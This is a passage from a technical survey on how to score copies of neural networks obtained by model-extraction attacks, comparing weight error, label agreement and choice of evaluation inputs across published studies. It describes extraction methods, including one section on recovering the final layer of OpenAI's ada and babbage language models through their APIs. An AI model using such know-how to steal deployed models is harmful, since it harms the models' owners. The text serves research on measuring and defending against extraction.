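| 784-128-1 | Carlini and colleagues | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
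| 10-20-20-1 | Carlini and colleagues | $7 \times 10^{-12}$ | $4 \times 10^{-14}$ | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ |

One paper reports an average error below one millionth for an attack, while the other reports a largest error of about 0.3 for the same attack. The papers used different networks, but rare, large errors would produce this pattern.

The last row shows that weight error is not a rough estimate of output error. In that row, the output error is almost 200 times smaller than the largest weight error, while for the more precise copy of the 784-128-1 network it is about eight times larger. Weight errors can add up across many inputs, cancel out, or affect a neuron that contributes little to the output.

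Carlini and colleagues calculated the upper bounds in the last column from the aligned weights, by following the error through the network. Let a layer have true weights $A$ and biases $b$, and let the copy have $\hat A$ and $\hat b$. If the layer receives $h$ in the target and $\hat h$ in the copy, then

$$\|(\hat A \hat h + \hat b) - (A h + b)\| \;\le\; \|\hat A - A\|\,\|h\| + \|\hat A\|\,\|\hat h - h\| + \|\hat b - b\|$$

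For a vector, $\|\cdot\|$ is its length, and for a matrix it is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The terms on the right of the inequality are the errors from this layer's weights, from earlier layers, and from the biases. ReLU never increases a difference, so the scorer can apply the inequality to each layer in turn.

The formula printed in the paper instead multiplies this layer's weight error by the inherited error and adds the bias error. The inherited error is zero in the first layer, so the formula would give an output error of zero there whenever the biases match, however wrong the weights are. The published bounds may still be correct if the code used another version of the formula, but anyone who reuses the method should start from the inequality above.

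The inequality also allows larger errors for longer input vectors, so it matters which inputs are permitted. The paper describes the inputs in one place as numbers between 0 and 1, and in another as vectors whose length is less than the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, the second description allows a length of almost 784, while an all-white image has a length of 28. An output error of 9 may therefore come from inputs far outside the range of ordinary images.

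### Recovering weights from labels alone

Later attacks recover weights even when the target returns only labels. Their goal is still an equivalent network rather than the original numbers, as *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) explains for weight recovery in general. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, report the following results for a small MNIST network and a larger CIFAR-10 network:

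| Network | Layer | Neurons recovered | Largest error in the recovered part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | All 64 | $5 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Small | 2 | All 64 | $4 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Small | 3 | 26 of 64 | $1 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Larger | 1 | All 256 | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Larger | 2 | 238 of 256 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ |

These results are for weights and biases before the attack has determined each neuron's sign. By that standard, network C would count as a perfect copy of network A. The attack on the larger network also found suitable inputs using the target's gradients, which a customer would not have.

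The largest error covers only the neurons that the attack recovered. In the small network's third layer, Chen and colleagues stopped at 26 neurons to keep the experiment practical, so the tiny error covers less than half the layer. A paper should always report the share of neurons recovered alongside the error.

Even a high share of recovered neurons can be misleading, because some neurons affect the output on far more inputs than others. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) report in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that missing a single neuron that is almost always active can stop an attack from going further, and that ignoring the neuron causes a non-negligible error. Such a neuron contributes to the output on nearly every input.

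An attack can also miss individual weights. It gets information about a neuron from inputs at which that neuron is about to switch on. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) calls a weight unreachable if the preceding neuron is never active on those inputs. Unreachable weights lower the share of a layer that an attack can recover, especially deeper in the network. They can still affect the output when both neurons are active, so the paper uses information from other layers to recover them.

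The share of neurons recovered also depends on the test for counting a neuron as recovered. In one version of the attack by Biswas and colleagues, the program kept a candidate neuron only if it was close enough to the true one. This test guarantees that the accepted neurons have small errors, and a real copier could not apply it. In another version, when the researchers turned off one kind of access to the target's internal values, the number of accepted neurons in a small network fell from 142 of 256 to 24.

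Biswas and colleagues also found high agreement without accurate weights. When they stopped using the target's weights to determine the neurons' signs, the signs became less accurate, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the target. For their two smallest targets, agreement over 40 runs ranged from 98.90% to 99.92% on 5,000 inputs not used to build or select the copies. Later training can compensate for wrong signs, as it did for the wrong biases in the copy that Jagielski and colleagues repaired.

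Exact recovery is a more sensible goal for side-channel attacks, which measure the computation itself and so can in principle distinguish two networks that always give the same output. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) measures the share of weights that such an attack gets wrong. Even with 150,000 recordings of power use, the attack did not recover every weight exactly, whereas a simulated attack on the AES cipher needed fewer than ten recordings to find the whole key. The error rate fell quickly to zero in the last layer but only slowly in the layer before it. This measure counts a tiny error and a wrong sign equally. That makes sense for a cipher key, because one wrong bit ruins decryption, but it makes the error rate a weak indicator of how well a copied network works.

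### One layer of a language model

Parameter distance can measure how accurately part of a model was recovered, which label agreement cannot do. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models. That layer alone could not answer prompts, so they could only compare its weights with the real ones.

The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of $h$ internal numbers by a matrix $W$ to produce one logit for each of $l$ tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. The attack finds $\tilde W = WG^{-1}$ for some unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$. No query can reveal $G$, because the rest of the model could multiply its internal numbers by $G$ and produce the same logits:

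$$(WG^{-1})(Gv) = Wv$$

The researchers therefore chose the $G$ that brought $\tilde W G$ as close as possible to the true $W$, then calculated the RMS error between the two. The error was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, and ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006 across six open models.

The RMS difference between random weights and the real ones was about 0.02. The paper describes this as more than 100 to 500 times the error of the recovered weights, but the rounded figures give a wider range, from about 30 times for babbage to almost 700 times for the best open model. The paper's summary also gives the error for the OpenAI models as a "mean squared error" of $10^{-4}$. Taken literally, that would be an RMS error of 0.01, which is half the value for random weights and much larger than the errors in the detailed results.

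The close match is evidence of recovery even though $G$ is chosen to fit the true weights, because $G$ has too few adjustable numbers to make an arbitrary matrix fit well. For LLaMA 65B, $h$ is 8,192 and $l$ is 32,000, so the scorer can adjust 67 million numbers to match a matrix of 262 million. Fitting a random matrix in this way would remove only about $h/l$, or 26%, of the squared error, leaving an RMS error about 86% of the size of the true weights. If $h$ and $l$ were equal, almost any matrix would fit perfectly, and the score would be meaningless.

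A copier might be able to remove this ambiguity if the model stores each weight in only 4 or 8 bits. Only the right matrix among the candidates would then consist entirely of permitted values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

### Weight change as a predictor of risk

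In *MER-Inspector*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead use weights to help a model's owner estimate, before any copy exists, how easily someone could copy it. Their measure, Model Recovery Complexity (MRC), uses the change in the target's weights during training, so the neurons already correspond and need no alignment.

The calculation starts with $\Delta_f$, the change in the target's outputs on its training inputs. It also uses a matrix $\Theta$ that records, for each pair of inputs, how similarly small changes in the weights affect the outputs. Under an approximation that works best for very wide networks,

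$$\mathrm{MRC} = \Delta_f^\top \Theta^{-1} \Delta_f = \Delta_\theta^\top P\, \Delta_\theta$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is the change in the weights and $P$ keeps only the part of that change that affects the outputs on the training inputs.

The formula for MRC gives the squared length of the part of the target's weight change that a copier can learn. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as the distance between that part and the whole change, which is a different quantity. If the weights change by (3, 4) and the copier can learn only the first number, the formula gives 9, while the squared distance is 16. If the copier can learn both, the formula rises to 25 and the distance falls to 0. A low MRC is better read as a sign that training changed the model little in ways that its outputs reveal. MRC can still be a useful predictor, because its usefulness depends on the experimental results rather than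 the interpretation.

The researchers trained 16 architectures on each of five image datasets and copied all the models. They tested how often their measures correctly predicted which of two models the attack would copy with higher label agreement, where random guessing would be right half the time.

| Models compared | Target's accuracy alone | MRC alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family of architectures | 53.70% | 88.89% | 79.63% |
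| Different families | 89.78% | 55.38% | 93.01% |
| All pairs | 85.00% | 70.42% | 89.58% |

MRC helps most when models are similar. For example, across three ResNets of increasing depth on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 90.94% to 92.41%, but the copies' agreement with the originals fell from 81.35% to 80.31%. MRC rose from 0.0035 to 0.0074, correctly indicating that the deeper networks were harder to copy.

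The results for models in the same family come from only 54 test cases. The full set of cases includes every pair twice, once in each order. Unless both orders of a pair always went into the same split, the predictor may have seen some test pairs in reverse during training. A fairer test would leave whole architectures or datasets out of training.

MRC's main advantage is speed. For a model with almost 40 million parameters, the calculation took 269 seconds with 100 training inputs, compared with 2,980 seconds for even a simple extraction attack. An owner can use MRC to decide which of several similar models to release, but not to judge how good a particular copy is, because the calculation doesn't involve any copy.

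## Why does agreement change with the inputs on which it is measured?

Label agreement, unlike parameter distance, has to be measured on a set of inputs, and the choice of inputs can change the score a great deal. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the same copies agreed with their target on 93.4% of test images, 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of images of random noise.

### What the target's answers leave open

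Training on the target's answers shapes the substitute's output on the queried inputs and, usually, on similar ones. On inputs far from the queries, the substitute's output depends on its architecture, initial weights and any pretraining.

Shafran and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-class model whose inputs are points $(x, y)$. The task only involves points with $x$ between 20 and 80, where the boundary between the classes is the line $y = x$. If the boundary is straight everywhere, two data points, from inside or outside that range, are enough to find it. If it changes direction at $x = 20$ and $x = 80$, the copier must find five numbers and needs at least six points, including some from each of the three regions.

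Suppose $x$ and $y$ both run from 0 to 100. The target's boundary follows $y = x$ in the middle, where $x$ is between 20 and 80, but is flat at a height of 20 to the left and 80 to the right. A copier who queries only the middle may well choose the line $y = x$ for the whole square. The copy then agrees with the target on 100% of the middle, 90% of the rest and 96% of the whole square.

A model's owner can deliberately make agreement differ between inputs. Shafran and colleagues built hybrid targets that use the original model for familiar inputs and a second model with different decision boundaries for unfamiliar ones. A copy could match such a target on every test image and still often disagree with it on other inputs.

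*DeepTracer* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the queries but kept the task fixed. The target classified CIFAR-10 images, and every copy had the target's architecture. With CIFAR-10 images as queries, the copy's accuracy was 2.22% below the target's. The gap was 4.34% with TinyImageNet, 5.62% with CIFAR-100 and 9.88% with NICO, which are other collections of photographs. With Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the copy's accuracy was only 31.88%. These figures measure accuracy, not agreement, but a copy that is usually wrong must often disagree with an accurate target.

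### Four kinds of evaluation input

Extraction papers use four main kinds of evaluation input, and each suits a different practical question.

| Inputs | Source | Practical question |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Held-out data like the target's training data, usually its test set | Would the target's ordinary customers get the same answers from the copy? |
| Out-of-distribution | Realistic data from a source unlike the training data | Would the answers still match for different users or in a different setting? |
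| Uniform | Random values spread evenly over the permitted input space | On how much of the input space do the models agree? |
| Adversarial | Real inputs with slight alterations that make a model change its answer | Do the two models fail in the same way? |

Natural data usually occupy a tiny part of the input space, so Jagielski and colleagues expect high agreement on such data to be much easier to achieve than functional equivalence. Even among inputs of the same kind, some can matter more than others, depending on what the copy is for. For example, someone who wants to use the copy for membership inference should care about agreement on unusual records as well as typical ones.

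"Out-of-distribution" covers both mild and drastic changes. Oliynyk and colleagues classify copiers' query data by whether it comes from the same problem domain, a distinction that is also useful for scoring. For a classifier of chest X-rays, X-rays from another hospital are in the problem domain, while holiday photographs are outside it. No diagnosis is correct for a holiday photograph, so test accuracy has no meaning there, but a scorer can still check whether two models give it the same label.

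Agreement can be higher on other inputs than on test data. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* reports scores for copies of both ordinary and spiking networks. Each attack began with 100 real images and altered them to create more queries, up to a budget of 102,400. The table shows agreement for the ordinary networks, averaged over three runs.

| How the attack altered images | MNIST, test | MNIST, uniform | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-10, uniform |
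|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step away from the current label | 96.1% | 60.0% | 24.4% | 65.4% |
| Several small steps away from the current label | 87.0% | 21.1% | 22.6% | 62.9% |
| Several steps towards a random other label | 98.4% | 62.1% | 24.9% | 60.3% |
| Random shifts in brightness or colour | 83.4% | 30.9% | 30.7% | 14.6% |

For MNIST's handwritten digits, every copy agreed with its original more often on test images than on noise, but for CIFAR-10's photographs, three of the four copies agreed much more often on noise. This may be because the original and the copy both gave most of the noise the same few labels, which a copy can learn to do without learning to recognise photographs.

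The choice of inputs also changes which attack looks best. On CIFAR-10, the attack that shifted colours had the highest agreement on test images but the lowest on noise, by more than 45 percentage points. Agreement on noise also varied between runs, but only by up to 18 points.

### Changing the mix of inputs

Agreement can change even when the evaluation set contains the same types of input in different proportions. Suppose a copy agrees with the target on 97% of common inputs and 60% of rare ones. If 95% of the evaluation inputs are common, overall agreement is

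$$0.95 \times 97\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 95.2\%$$

If half the inputs are common and half are rare, agreement is 78.5%. A reader who knows the agreement for each group can calculate the overall agreement for any other mix, as long as the inputs within each group stay similar.

The new total may be much less certain than the old one. In a test set of 10,000 inputs, 500 of them rare, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points for the 95.2% and about 1.1 points for the 78.5%. The second error is larger because the 500 rare inputs now count for half of that score.

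When the agreement for each group is unknown, a scorer can still limit the damage. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under the old distribution and $q(x)$ its probability under the new one. If no input is more than $c$ times as likely as before, then $q(x) \le c\,p(x)$ for every input, and

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\mathbb{1}[f(x) \ne g(x)] \;\le\; c \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[f(x) \ne g(x)]$$

The left side is the disagreement under the new distribution, and the sum on the right is the disagreement under the old one. Disagreement can therefore grow by at most a factor of $c$. The same argument works for average total variation distance, or any other distance that is never negative.

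In the example, the share of rare inputs rises from 5% to 50%, so $c$ is 10. The old disagreement was 4.85%, so the new one can be at most 48.5%. It is actually 21.5%, because many of the original disagreements were on common inputs, whose share fell. It would reach 48.5% only if every original disagreement were on a rare input.

No bound holds for inputs that could not occur under the old distribution. A copy might agree with the target on every handwritten digit and disagree on every letter. Even if all inputs are possible under both distributions, $c$ may be too large to be useful. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of being in-distribution for the CIFAR-10 models they studied. Moving from uniform inputs to photographs would therefore make some inputs at least ten million times as likely, so even 99.999% agreement on uniform inputs would not guarantee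 any agreement on photographs.

### How much depends on chance in training

Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely a trained copy can match its target under ideal conditions. They used Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing, and gave the copier the target's training images and every detail of its training procedure. The copier queried the target to label the images, then trained the copy on them.

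In this procedure, the network's initial weights and the order in which it processes the training images both depend on random numbers. A number called a seed determines each set of random choices, so the researchers could repeat the target's choices or change them. They used the target's seed and two others for both the initial weights and the image order. They ran each of the nine combinations ten times, producing the 90 models mentioned in the paper's appendix.

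The researchers then compared labels on three sets of inputs. The first was the ordinary test set, on which the base accuracy was 90%. The second contained adversarial versions of the test images, made on the target with the one-step method FGSM. Each pixel could change by up to 25 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The third was uniform noise.

| Seeds that the copy shared with the target | Test images | Adversarial inputs | Uniform inputs |
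|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and image order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Image order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Initial weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

The paper describes these scores in one place as agreement among the ten models from repeated runs and in another as fidelity, which is agreement with the target. The second meaning is more likely, because the paper sorts the results by whether the seeds match the target's.

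With different seeds, disagreement was about five times as high on adversarial inputs as on test images, and six times as high on noise. Matching both seeds raised agreement by only 0.3 percentage points on test images, but by 6.5 on adversarial inputs and 5.5 on noise. We should expect this if the training data largely determine the labels of ordinary images, while the labels of other inputs depend more on chance.

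Matching only one seed did not help. Agreement on adversarial inputs was slightly lower than when both seeds differed, which suggests that differences of a point or two mean little. The gain from matching both seeds is larger, but it was measured with only one pair of seeds.

Even with both seeds matched, the copies did not reproduce the target. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the rest of the disagreement to the graphics processors (GPUs) that ran the training. GPUs can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences can grow during training. Different training labels may also have contributed. If the target learned from the true labels and the copies from the target's answers, the labels differed wherever the target misclassified a training image.

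### Is there a ceiling for trained copies?

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even a copier with the target's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% agreement. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) repeats 93.4% as the maximum that such a copier reached, in a sentence that omits the dataset and the evaluation inputs, so a reader could easily mistake it for a general limit on copies made by training.

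That result is not a ceiling on agreement, because the experiment used one small dataset, one architecture and one training method, and other trained copies have reached higher agreement. In the same paper, a copy of a house-number classifier reached 97.61% agreement using 4,000 queries. The target was right on 97.36% of the test images and the copy on 97.07%, so they had to agree on at least 94.4% of them, which is already above the supposed ceiling.

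The researchers also report higher scores on Fashion-MNIST itself. In preliminary experiments, agreement rose from 95% to 96.5% when the copier also had access to the target's gradients, which show how the target's output responds to small changes in the input. An ordinary prediction service does not provide gradients.

*CaBaGe* (2024) used generative networks to create its queries. On CIFAR-10, it reached 97.32% agreement when the target returned probabilities and 90.98% when it returned labels. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 89.56% and 70.54%. The highest agreement that training can achieve therefore depends on the task and on what the target returns.

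More queries may also raise agreement. The Fashion-MNIST copies learned only from the target's training images. Stanton and colleagues found that students matched their teachers more closely on test data as the distillation dataset grew.

The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that some of the target's behaviour depends on random events in its own training. Even a copier that knows the training data and procedure can learn this behaviour only from the target's answers. Averaging several copies could reduce the randomness from the copier's own training, but it would not recover the effects of random events in the target's training.

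### The influence of pretraining

Many copiers start from a public pretrained model instead of random weights. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) studied targets made by adapting such a model with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The pretrained part, called the backbone, therefore strongly influences the target's outputs on inputs that the adaptation did not cover.

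The researchers expected a nearly perfect copy to match its target on in-distribution data but not necessarily on other data, especially if the copy had a different backbone. To test this, they adapted one backbone into two targets, one to recognise 200 species of birds and the other to recognise 67 types of indoor scene. They trained substitutes with another backbone on the targets' training images. The targets' backbone had learned from ImageNet-21k. The substitutes' backbone had learned by filling in hidden parts of images from ImageNet-1k, a smaller collection.

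The researchers calculated the cross-entropy between the two models' probabilities for each evaluation image. The cross-entropy was higher on CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images, than on held-out test images, for both birds and indoor scenes. They say the different backbones are the likely reason.

The result fits the mechanism, but cross-entropy also rises when the target is less certain. Some of the increase on CC3M may therefore come from the target's uncertainty rather than from poor copying. Using KL divergence would remove this effect. A second substitute with the target's own backbone would help test the mechanism.

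Other results in the paper give better evidence that pretraining matters. One attack used 10,000 queries from CC3M to copy the bird classifier. The copy was right on 70.95% of test images if it had the target's backbone, but on only 6.77% if it had the other one. When the queries were artificial images of birds, the figures were 75.35% and 45.70%. The backbone therefore mattered more when the queries were unlike the task. However, the other backbone may also have been a weaker starting point for recognising birds, so the drop may not be due only to the mismatch.

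### Natural changes in the data

The shift from bird photographs to general web images is drastic. In practice, a copy's inputs are more likely to change mildly, such as through different customers, cameras or incomes. Direct measurements of how well extracted copies agree with their targets after such changes are hard to find, so the closest evidence comes from related research.

*Faithful to What?* (2025), a study of simple models used to explain complicated ones, compares a neural network with a linear imitation of it on California housing data. The training data came from districts in the middle 80% of the income distribution, and the tests covered that range and the 10% at each end. The linear model's fidelity score fell to 0.289 for the lowest incomes but stayed stable for the highest. Testing only one end would have been misleading about the other, even though both lay just outside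 the training range.

A linear model is much simpler than a typical substitute, so the drop may be a different size in extraction. The paper also makes the more general point that an imitation can continue to match a network closely while the network becomes worse at the task. High agreement under a natural change in the data is therefore no evidence that either model still works well.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) studied neural networks that were not extracted copies. For many natural changes in the data, a network's accuracy on the new data follows a linear trend with its accuracy on the old data. The paper found that in those cases, the agreement between pairs of networks follows the same line, even if their architectures differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) uses this pattern to estimate the accuracy of large pretrained models on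 new data without true labels.

This pattern could provide a baseline for judging copies. If a copy and its target agree on 95% of the old data, the line for unrelated networks might predict 85% agreement on the new data. Measured agreement of 92% would then suggest that the copy had learned more about the target's behaviour on the new data than its agreement on the old data implied. The comparison would work only for changes in the data that produce a linear trend, and someone would first have to check that extracted copies do not follow a different line.

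Sometimes the choice of inputs makes little difference. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) extracted random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. On COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending by criminal defendants, agreement was often very similar on uniformly sampled inputs and on test data. This is plausible for an attack that explores the whole input space, because the target's answers then constrain the copy everywhere.

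### Adversarial inputs from the target or from the copy

The adversarial scores in the Fashion-MNIST experiment come from inputs crafted against the target model. Crafting them against the copy instead could give a different result for the same two models.

Suppose both models label an image "shirt". Altering it in one direction changes the target's label to "coat" at a size of 0.02 and the copy's at 0.05. The models disagree on an image altered just enough to fool the target, because the copy still labels it "shirt", but they agree on one altered just enough to fool the copy, because both label it "coat". Methods such as FGSM make alterations of a fixed size, but they choose the direction that seems most likely to fool one model, and that direction may be less likely to fool the other.

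Agreement can differ greatly between inputs made to fool the target and inputs made to fool the copy if one model is harder to fool. For example, the two models might agree on all the original images, while inputs made to fool the target change its label 90% of the time and the copy's only 15% of the time. The models disagree whenever only one label changes, so they agree on at most 25% of these inputs. If inputs made to fool the copy change its label 20% of the time and the target's 30% of the time, the models could agree on as many as 90% of them.

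Which inputs to use depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to attack the target through a copy should measure agreement on adversarial inputs made using the copy, the kind used in tests of transfer rate. FGSM needs the gradients of the model it attacks, so someone who can only send queries could not run it directly on the target. Agreement on these inputs differs from the transfer rate, because an alteration that changes neither model's label counts as agreement but not as a successful transfer.

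An advantage of making the inputs on the target is that several copies can be compared on the same set. If the scorer makes a new set on each copy, differences in the scores may come from the inputs. If a copy is hard to fool, many of the alterations made on it would change nothing, and its agreement could look high for that reason alone.

### Scoring on the copier's own queries

Agreement is usually too high when it is measured on queries the copy was trained on. A copier may reuse those queries for scoring because they have already paid for the target's answers. In the extreme case, a program could store all the queries with their labels and answer "cat" to everything else. It would agree with the target on 100% of the stored queries but be useless on new images.

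A partial overlap has a smaller effect. Suppose 30% of the evaluation inputs were also training queries, and the copy agrees with the target on 99% of those and 90% of the rest. The reported score would be 92.7%, which is 2.7 points above the agreement on new inputs.

Setting some queries aside before training is better, but a random split may not be enough. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, some attacks doubled the set of queries in each of ten rounds by adding an altered version of every image. This turned 100 original images into 102,400 inputs, about a thousand versions of each. If a scorer held out a random tenth of these, almost every held-out input would closely resemble some training inputs. The scorer should instead hold out all the versions of certain originals.

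Held-out queries can also make a copy look worse than it is. Some attacks choose inputs near the decision boundary, where the models are most likely to differ, so agreement on a held-out sample of these queries may be lower than on ordinary customers' inputs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, which scores copies made with 500 queries, therefore interprets its fidelity score as applying to the distribution of the evaluation queries.

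Agreement can also be higher on the target's training data than on new data, even if the copier never queried those examples. The target is usually more accurate on examples it has learned from, and a good copy will often label them correctly too. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend checking the copier's data for overlap with both the target's training data and the test data. They also advise against querying with part of a standard test set and scoring on the rest, because even a small change in the test set can matter when two attacks have similar scores.

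## What can random inputs show about the whole input space?

A test set contains only the kinds of input that someone happened to collect. To learn about the rest of the input space, a scorer can draw inputs at random and compare the two models' labels. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues reported an error rate for each kind of input:

$$R_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f(x), g(x)\big) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{unif}} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} d\big(f(x), g(x)\big)$$

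Here $D$ is the test set, $U$ is a set of inputs drawn uniformly from the whole permitted space, and $d$ is the label distance. One minus either error is therefore label agreement. The test error uses no true labels, despite its name.

The uniform error estimates the share of the input space on which the models disagree. Tramèr and colleagues found that 10,000 random inputs gave stable estimates.

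One target was a small neural network that predicted a person's race, in five categories, from census records in the Adult dataset. The attack sent random queries and used the returned probabilities to solve for the network's 2,225 parameters.

| Queries | Test agreement | Uniform agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

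With 1,112 queries, the models disagreed three times as often on random inputs as on test records. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern when they copied simpler models from labels alone. They suggest that test records lie farther from the decision boundaries on average, so a slightly misplaced boundary affects fewer of them.

The order is reversed in the last row, but chance could easily explain the difference. An agreement of 99.99% means one disagreement in 10,000 random inputs, and 99.96% means about six in roughly 14,000 test records.

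### Branches that one kind of input misses

Random inputs are most useful for tabular data in which every feature has a known range, and especially for decision trees. A tree divides the input space into boxes, one for each leaf, and gives each box a label. Random inputs may reveal a wrong label in a box that contains no test records.

Tramèr and colleagues copied eight public trees from BigML. Their attack changed one feature at a time and watched for a change in the reply, which contained a label and a confidence value. If two leaves gave the same reply, the attack could miss the split between them. Four copies scored 100% on both kinds of input, and nearly all the leaves of those trees gave distinct replies. The other four scored as follows:

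| What the tree predicts | Leaves | Distinct replies | Test agreement | Uniform agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an email is spam | 219 | 78 | 87.20% | 100.00% |
| How a person likes steak cooked | 193 | 28 | 92.45% | 86.40% |
| Whether an email is important | 109 | 55 | 99.13% | 99.90% |
| How happy a person is | 159 | 113 | 99.98% | 99.61% |

A second version of the attack also sent queries with some features left blank, which reveals more of the tree. Its copy of the happiness tree matched the target on 100.00% of test records but only 99.65% of random inputs, so the copy still had errors that did not show up on the test set.

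The spam tree shows the opposite problem. The first copy gave the wrong label to about one test email in eight, yet no random input revealed an error. This is probably because most words are absent from most emails, so real emails occupy a small part of the input space. Suppose a feature measures how often a word occurs, on a scale from 0 to 20, and the tree tests whether the value is below 0.1. Most emails may pass, but a random value passes only 0.5% of the time. If an input must pass five such tests to reach a leaf, a random input reaches it about three times in a trillion.

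*SoK* recommends uniform sampling to support a claim that a copy has recovered the target's whole function. It cites *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, which used 3,000 random inputs as well as a test set. Using both is better than using a test set alone, but the spam tree would have passed the check on random inputs.

In that study, the two scores for COMPAS forests differed by at most about two percentage points. COMPAS has only five features here, three with two possible values and two with whole-number values. If each whole-number feature had 50 possible values, there would be 20,000 possible inputs, and a scorer could check them all.

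Sampling is also unnecessary when the scorer has both trees. The overlap of two boxes is itself a box, so its share of the space is easy to calculate. Adding up the overlaps between leaves with different labels gives the exact uniform error:

$$R_{\text{unif}} = \sum_{\substack{\text{leaves } A \text{ of } f,\; B \text{ of } g \\ \text{with different labels}}} \frac{\text{volume}(A \cap B)}{\text{volume of the input space}}$$

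For two trees with 219 leaves each, that means checking about 48,000 pairs. The calculation would also list every faulty region, however small.

Even an exact uniform error depends on the range and scale the scorer chooses for each feature. Suppose two models disagree only about people with incomes between $40,000 and $50,000. If the scorer draws incomes evenly between 0 and $100,000, the uniform error is 10%. If the range runs to $10 million, the error is 0.1%. If the scorer instead draws the logarithm of income evenly between $1,000 and $10 million, the error is 2.4%. A paper that reports a uniform error should therefore state the range and scale of each feature.

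The Adult network has 105 inputs because each category, such as "married" or "divorced", becomes a separate column. If a scorer draws every column independently, a random input can describe someone who is both married and divorced. Drawing one value for each original feature, such as marital status, avoids these impossible records.

### Why random images are a poor test

An image made of random pixels looks like the static on an old television, and one such image looks much like another. Take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The average brightness of a random image is 0.5, with a standard deviation of only

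$$\frac{0.289}{\sqrt{784}} \approx 0.01$$

Almost every random image therefore has an average brightness between 0.47 and 0.53. A handwritten digit is mostly black, so even a huge random sample would contain nothing like one.

A classifier must still give each of these images a label, and it may give nearly all of them the same one. If the target labels 95% of noise images "8", a program that always answers "8" has a uniform agreement of 95%. A copy with 96% agreement may be little better. If it agrees with the target on every image the target labels "8", it agrees on only a fifth of the other images.

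A scorer can detect this problem by reporting how often the target gives its most common label on the random inputs. Without that figure, it is hard to interpret results such as the roughly 60% agreement on noise for the Fashion-MNIST copies.

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measured both kinds of agreement for two image classifiers, one that recognised MNIST digits and one that recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign. It compared an attack from Tramèr and colleagues, which uses only artificial images, with attacks that start from ten real images per class and alter them repeatedly. The Tramèr attack uses a quarter of its queries on random images and the rest on points between them, close to the copy's decision boundary. All the attacks used more than 100,000 queries.

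| Attack | Test score, digits | Test score, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Only artificial images | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| Earlier attack that alters real images | 95.1% | 16.9% |
| Best attack by Juuti and colleagues | 97.9% | 62.5% |

In a preliminary comparison of four attacks on the digit classifier, the attack that used only artificial images produced the copy that agreed most often with the target on 4,000 random images. Choosing a copy by that result alone would have meant picking one that was useless for reading digits. The copy had learned how the target labels noise, which evidently revealed little about how the target labels handwriting.

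The other attacks in that comparison started with about 10% uniform agreement, which is what two unrelated models would average if they picked among ten labels at random. But this figure is averaged over ten runs, and it could also be 10% if each model assigned just one label to all random inputs, in which case each run would score either 0% or 100%. Publishing the results of individual runs would distinguish between these cases.

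The test scores in the table are not ordinary label agreement either. Juuti and colleagues used a macro-averaged F-score, which treats the target's labels as correct, calculates a score for each class and averages the results. The score for a class is

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the copy's uses of a label that match the target, and recall is the share of the target's uses that the copy matches. With ten equally common classes, a model that always gives the same label agrees with the target on 10% of inputs, but its macro-averaged F-score is only 1.8% because nine of the ten classes score zero. On the traffic signs, such a model would score about 0.2% if the target gave that label to 4.5% of the images. The copy's score of 0.2% is therefore what we would expect if it gave almost every traffic sign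 the same label.

Juuti and colleagues chose the F-score so that rare traffic signs would count as much as common ones. They used ordinary agreement for the random images, where one label is more likely to dominate.

### How much a finite sample can rule out

Suppose two models disagree on a share $q$ of the input space. The probability that $n$ random inputs all miss the disagreement is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on $q$ for a copy that shows no disagreement:

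$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Random inputs without a disagreement | 95% upper limit on the share of the space |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% |
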